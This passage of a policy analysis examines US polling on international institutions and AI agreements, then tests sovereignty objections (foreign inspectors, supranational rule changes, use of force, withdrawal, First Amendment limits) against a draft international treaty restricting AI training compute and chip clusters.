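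Such support seldom puts much pressure on senators. In the 2025 survey, 39 per cent of Americans called strengthening the UN very important, compared with 73 per cent for protecting American jobs. A senator who rejects a UN treaty is unlikely to lose many voters over it, and just over a third of the Senate can block ratification.

Polls offer little evidence that opponents of international institutions feel more strongly than supporters do. YouGov found that 29 per cent of Republicans had a very unfavourable opinion of the UN, while 38 per cent of Democrats had a very favourable one.

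A better explanation is that opponents were organised. Home-schooling parents and gun owners believed that a particular treaty threatened something they valued, and they belonged to groups that could tell them when to call their senators. People who vaguely approved of the UN had no comparable reason to act. Republican senators also have to win primaries, and two-thirds of Republicans in the Chicago Council's survey identified with the MAGA movement.

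### Polls on AI agreements

In the summer of 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland asked Americans about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. The treaty would also create an international agency to enforce the ban. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 75 per cent of Republicans and 77 per cent of Democrats wanted the United States to work towards it. Overall support was 74 per cent, down from 81 per cent in 2024.

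Respondents read a briefing and arguments on both sides before answering. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against the treaty convincing. These included the claims that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that enemies could gain an advantage if the United States limited itself. The second claim is a version of the unequal burden objection. Most respondents still supported the treaty after considering it.

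The survey is much weaker evidence about sovereignty, because the program's summary of the proposal and the arguments does not mention foreign inspectors, a UN role or the loss of American control. Respondents also saw arguments on both sides, so the result cannot show how much any one argument changed their minds. An experiment could measure the effect of one such argument by warning a randomly chosen half of respondents that foreign officials would inspect American laboratories.

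Concern about AI itself was widespread by the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. But someone who wants independent standards may want an American agency to set them, as Hawley does.

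Rivalry with China could also reduce support for an agreement. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a political group, found that 82 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI. Majorities in both parties shared this distrust, unlike hostility to the UN.

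Republican support for the weapons treaty may also be fragile. Fordham and Flynn cite research showing that loyal party supporters tend to adopt their leaders' public positions. The Maryland survey ended more than a year before Trump denounced international control of AI at the UN.

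## How each objection would apply to an international AI agreement

The Maryland survey described its weapons treaty only in outline. A complete draft is a harder test because it has to specify who inspects, who decides and who pays. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is such a draft, with fifteen articles and a commentary. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the group wants a treaty because superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

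Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and the Trump administration rejects anything like it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that its drafters are not policymakers or well versed in international law, so some of the problems below may be mistakes that negotiators would fix.

### What the draft contains

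The draft bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system, so the draft limits the computing used in training, measured in single steps of arithmetic called floating-point operations (FLOP).

- *Training.* Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times as much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
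- *Chips.* Under Articles V to VII, governments must declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They must also accept continuous monitoring of these clusters and of chip factories.
- *Research.* Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.
- *Government.* Article III creates an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, which acts by consensus. It supervises a Coalition Technical Body under a director-general.
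- *Enforcement.* Articles X to XII provide for challenge inspections, findings of violation and "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes.
- *Exit.* Article XV lets a country leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters.

### A private data centre in Texas

The objection to foreign inspectors applies immediately, because Chinese officials would work inside American data centres. The Senate accepted foreign inspectors in chemical plants after Condition 28 required warrants, so Congress might copy that requirement. Suppose it did, and a company in Texas owned a data centre with 20,000 AI chips.

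The company would have to declare a site of that size. Before a routine inspection, the American government would ask for the company's consent and tell it in writing who the inspectors were and how they had chosen the site. Under the U.S. Code, the owner of a chemical plant may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason".

If the Texas company refused, the government would need an administrative warrant from a federal judge. In the chemical system, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) obtains the warrant and escorts the inspectors throughout, according to 15 C.F.R. Part 716. The government's sworn statement must show that the treaty is in force, that the site is subject to routine inspection and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure. It must also state what the inspectors want to see and how long they want to inspect.

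The statement does not have to include evidence of wrongdoing. If it covers these points, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, normally without hearing from the company. Anyone who then deliberately keeps the inspectors out breaks the law. Texas could not refuse the inspection on the company's behalf, but the president could, by deciding that it might threaten national security.

This procedure suits occasional visits. Federal regulations limit inspections at one class of chemical plant to 96 hours. The AI draft requires continuous monitoring, which is hard to fit into a warrant with a start and end date. The warrant exception for closely regulated industries may not help either. In 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running junkyards.

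Congress could instead make monitoring a condition of a licence to run a large cluster, so that owners agreed to it in advance. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. But those inspectors work for the American government, so the precedent doesn't extend to permanent inspection by foreigners. American officials could staff a cluster every day while foreign inspectors visited to check seals and records, but China would then have to trust the Americans between visits.

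Suppose the company had never declared the building, and China accused it of hiding a cluster there. Under the chemical weapons system, the international body must give the United States at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive. The owner has four hours to answer a request for consent, according to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. If the owner refuses, the Justice Department must seek a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law implementing the treaty. The judge sees the accusing country's reasons and any other evidence the American government has. The inspection can last up to 84 hours.

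Finding enough evidence could be difficult. Satellite images of cooling equipment and records of heavy electricity use would fit a hidden AI cluster, but in Texas they would also fit a bitcoin mine. Records of chip deliveries or a detailed account from an employee would be much stronger evidence. China might not want to reveal its intelligence sources to an American judge, so the draft's protections for whistleblowers could matter a lot.

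The draft allows only 24 hours between the Executive Council's decision and the inspectors' entry. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, it makes no allowance for constitutional limits on searches, so the United States would be in breach if the judge refused to allow one. Negotiators could add that allowance, but this would raise Pilon's dilemma, because China could then claim limits of its own.

The dispute might never reach a judge, because the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. That apparently lets the United States veto any inspection on its own soil. The chemical treaty makes an inspection much harder to block. An American veto would answer most sovereignty objections to challenge inspections, but China could also veto inspections in China, where American senators would most want them.

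### Protecting model weights

The data centre's most valuable secrets would probably be its models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied them could run the models without paying to develop them.

American law already protects chemical companies during treaty inspections. Inspectors may not look at financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the treaty requires it. The owner decides who takes a sample, and no sample may go to a foreign laboratory. Inspectors also need government authorisation to learn about technology covered by arms export rules, according to the regulations reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*.

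Similar rules for AI would let inspectors count chips, read serial numbers and check power and network records. If they needed to test a model, the company's staff could run the test on its own machines so that the weights never left the building. However, an AI agreement could not keep the ban on looking at research data, because training code and logs are the best evidence of how the chips have been used.

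The draft protects companies less than this. For any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must report all its training code and give the technical body copies of the model on request. Article X requires that body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering, but Article XIII bars countries from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. American negotiators would need to make clear that Article XIII prevails. If they also required the weights to stay on the company's premises, the technical body would have to trust that the model it tested there was the one the company had trained.

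### Monitoring by hardware

Chips that report on their own use could reduce the need for foreign inspectors. A secure chip might report only whether it was training a new model or running an old one, without revealing the model. Scher and colleagues expect such tools to allow fewer inspections, but they think current versions have security flaws that an owner could exploit. They cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand a capable government cheating in secret. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access, or owners would have to switch the chips off.

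Some Americans might object more to monitoring chips than to inspectors, because a chip reports all the time rather than only during a visit, and it might contain a hidden flaw that a foreign government could use for spying. Chips would also raise Fourth Amendment questions. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Jones* (2012) that police conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a car, and a company could argue that a compulsory monitor in its computers was similar.

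The draft makes this worse by allowing mechanisms that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. The United States would have to agree each time, but Scher and colleagues also mention "mutual killswitches" that would let China permanently shut down American clusters by itself. The Senate seems very unlikely to accept that.

One compromise would be to use chips that have no remote off switch and report to an American agency, which would pass a summary to China. China would then need some way to check the agency's honesty, and nobody outside the United States could stop the country from suddenly breaking the agreement. A cruder method is to connect chips with slow cables. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent large-scale training without the chips having to send data to anyone. Inspectors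 would still have to check the cables.

### Changing the limits after ratification

The draft lets the director-general change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions, but the text is unclear on whether a veto could end an emergency change sooner. This is a fairly pure case of the supranational body objection, because an official whom Americans did not elect could change a rule for American companies for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

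A case about the pesticide methyl bromide suggests that American courts would not automatically enforce such a change. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, rich countries agreed to stop producing the pesticide by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the members would approve at later meetings. In March 2004 the members approved 8,942 metric tons for critical uses in the United States, of which up to 7,659 tons could be newly produced. They also said that countries should take existing stocks into account.

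The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tons without subtracting those stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because it thought the agency had violated the members' decisions. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled that those decisions were not "law" that a federal court could enforce. The judges called the clause on critical uses an "agreement to agree" and treated the later decisions as political commitments. They wrote that if the members of a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit, no one would say that this had made American law.

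The judges were trying to avoid a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges did not rule that Congress could never do either. Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the decision was narrow and did not settle whether American courts must follow an international tribunal's judgments.

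Suppose the director-general halved the AI training limit. The treaty would require the United States to enforce the new limit, but an American company could probably keep following the old one until American law changed. *Medellín* left a similar gap between the country's treaty obligations and what its courts would enforce.

Congress could close the gap in several ways, two of which appear in the ozone laws. For methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". A fixed limit like this gives no power to foreigners, but Congress would have to pass a new law for every change. Elsewhere, Congress defined the Protocol to include later "adjustments" by its members. Updating AI limits this way would be much faster but would invite the constitutional challenge that the judges avoided. *NRDC* did not test that definition,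 because both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments.

It would be better to let an American agency adopt new training limits by emergency rule, within a range set by Congress. An American official would then make the rule and answer for it in an American court. Adopting the rule might take days or weeks, and other governments would have to accept that the agency could refuse.

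Article XIV needs a similar change, because amendments take effect for every member as soon as the Executive Council agrees. The Senate could bar the American representative from agreeing to an amendment without the Senate's consent, as it did for the chemical weapons treaty, though this might delay urgent amendments for months.

### Findings of violation and the use of force

The foreign court objection is weak because the draft has no court and the United States could apparently block a finding against itself. A government accused of cheating must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can find a violation, call for sanctions or require the country to give up AI hardware. But the council acts by consensus, so China could block findings too. During the chemical weapons treaty debate, Jon Kyl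 complained in the Congressional Record that punishment might depend on the UN Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes. The AI draft would let China use a veto even earlier, when the council decides whether anyone has cheated.

Negotiators could exclude the accused country from the vote, but on a two-member council, that would let China judge the United States alone. They could instead have a technical panel publish factual findings and let each government draw its own conclusions. Sovereigntists would probably prefer this, although a country that ignored the panel would face only whatever pressure other governments chose to apply.

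Article XII is a much bigger problem. It allows any member to use sabotage or military force, as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The Executive Council reviews the action only after it has started. Other members promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action or treat it as aggression, even if the target is a member. Read literally, the article would commit the United States not to strike back if China bombed an American data centre on good evidence.

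This is an extreme form of the freedom of action objection. Lodge feared that the League would oblige Americans to defend other countries, but the AI draft could oblige them not to respond to an attack on their own country. Some hawks might still like Article XII, because it would also support American strikes on a rogue state's data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that an agreement might leave such actions implicit, as similar treaties often do. Dropping the article would remove the objection but make the warning to cheats less explicit.

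### China, other countries and the budget

The draft sets the same training limits for every member, so it avoids the exemption for poorer countries that the Byrd-Hagel resolution condemned. But the same limits can burden some members more than others, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. They reply that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

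The unequal burden objection would then become an argument about cheating. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. The Senate could therefore insist that inspectors verify China's largest sites before American companies stop training. The draft's commentary suggests a similar sequence, starting with sites of more than 100,000 chips. But this delay would give governments more time to hide smaller clusters. China could try to train a model across many of these, which is why the draft restricts research on that technique.

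Countries without advanced AI developers would accept the same limits but have no vote on the Executive Council. This would avoid the complaint, made about the World Trade Organization, that small countries could outvote the United States. The lack of a vote might also persuade some of them to stay out, although they would have a strong incentive to join, because members could sell them AI chips but would normally refuse to supply outsiders. Their absence could matter, because Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

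American conservatives might be more troubled by a clause requiring the Executive Council to approve any transfer of the machines that make AI chips, even between two members. China could therefore stop the Dutch company ASML from sending an advanced machine to a factory in Arizona. Negotiators could make approval the default for countries with good inspection records, but those countries could then build up the capacity to make many more chips if they later left the agreement.

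The funding objection would apply less strongly, because only members of the Executive Council pay dues, and they must all agree on the budget and on each member's share. The United States would therefore have the control over spending that Senator Kassebaum wanted at the UN. The Senate could also cap American payments, as it did for the chemical weapons inspectorate. But a cap or a dispute in Congress could leave the technical body short of money, including for its inspections in China.

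### Military systems

The training limits apply to armed forces too. Article VII allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners, but it does not exempt those sites. Many senators would want a national security exemption like the one in the American agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Such an exemption could defeat the AI treaty's purpose, since either government could move a banned training run to a military base. Perimeter checks like those at the Utah missile plant would be less intrusive, and inspectors could measure a building's power use, heat and network traffic from outside. Scher and colleagues think these measurements would give some clues but probably not enough assurance.

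A narrower exemption might work better. The agreement could exempt weapons and small military computers that run existing models from inspection, but apply its rules for large clusters everywhere. The Pentagon would still have to give up training larger models, and a senator who thinks the military needs them would vote no, however well the inspections protected military secrets.

### State laws and free speech

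A federal law carrying out the AI draft would override conflicting state laws. In 1996, Pilon objected to Barry Kellman's claim that American duties under the chemical weapons treaty would "overrule all contradictory domestic state law". Kellman was right in most cases, but an AI treaty need not override much state law. Congress could preserve state AI laws unless they blocked an inspection or allowed training that the treaty bans. Companies would still face different rules in different states, but that would do little to weaken the treaty.

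Congress also probably would not need extra power from the treaty, because it can already regulate the commercial data centres and chip sales that the draft mainly covers. *Missouri v. Holland* would therefore matter much less here than it did to Bricker.

The research ban raises a harder constitutional question because it would stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited methods, and the First Amendment protects much scientific speech. A treaty cannot override that protection. Scher and colleagues cite American secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research as a precedent, but they note that courts have never settled whether those rules are constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

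The Senate could add its usual condition that nothing in the treaty requires an action the Constitution prohibits. Congress could then restrict government funding, exports and large experiments, and leave most publication alone. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years a single H100 could do work that now takes 16, and the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters would cover much less AI work. Protecting speech could therefore force governments to monitor much smaller computers.

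### Leaving the agreement

Patrick and Rabkin both treat the right to leave as a central protection of sovereignty. The draft agreement recognises that right but places heavy burdens on a country that uses it. During the 12-month notice period, the country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

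The chemical weapons treaty lets a member leave on 90 days' notice without surrendering its chemical industry. A similar clause for AI would satisfy many more senators, but a country could then keep its chips and start a banned training run as soon as the notice expired. Other governments would have to plan for this, especially since American presidents have often left treaties without asking Congress. A compromise might let a country keep its hardware but require monitoring to continue for a year or two after withdrawal. That would give other countries time to respond but would not stop a determined government.

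### Ranking the objections

The table ranks the objections by how directly they apply to the draft as written. The last column shows whether each ranking follows from the draft's text or depends on inference.

| Rank | Objection | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign inspectors | Chinese inspectors would approve training runs inside American data centres | Text |
| 2 | Freedom of action | Limits on military training, a promise not to answer some attacks, and a costly exit | Text |
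| 3 | Supranational body | One official could change American companies' limits for 30 days | Text |
| 4 | Constitutional supremacy | The research ban could conflict with the First Amendment | Inference about the courts |
| 5 | Unequal burden | The limits are equal, but the United States would give up a lead and China might cheat | Inference about costs and compliance |
| 6 | Funding | The United States would pay dues but could veto the budget | Text |
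| 7 | Foreign court | There is no court, and the United States could apparently block findings against itself | Inference about the consensus rule |

Ranking the objections by political force would probably produce a different order. The unequal burden objection might come first, because distrust of China is common in both parties, even among people who don't object to international bodies. This is also an inference, since no poll has compared these provisions.

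Small changes to the text could also change the order of the objections. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity, a category in the International Criminal Court's founding treaty. If negotiators took up that idea, an American researcher could face the kind of trial that the US government has spent more than twenty years trying to prevent. The foreign court objection would then move from last place to near the top.
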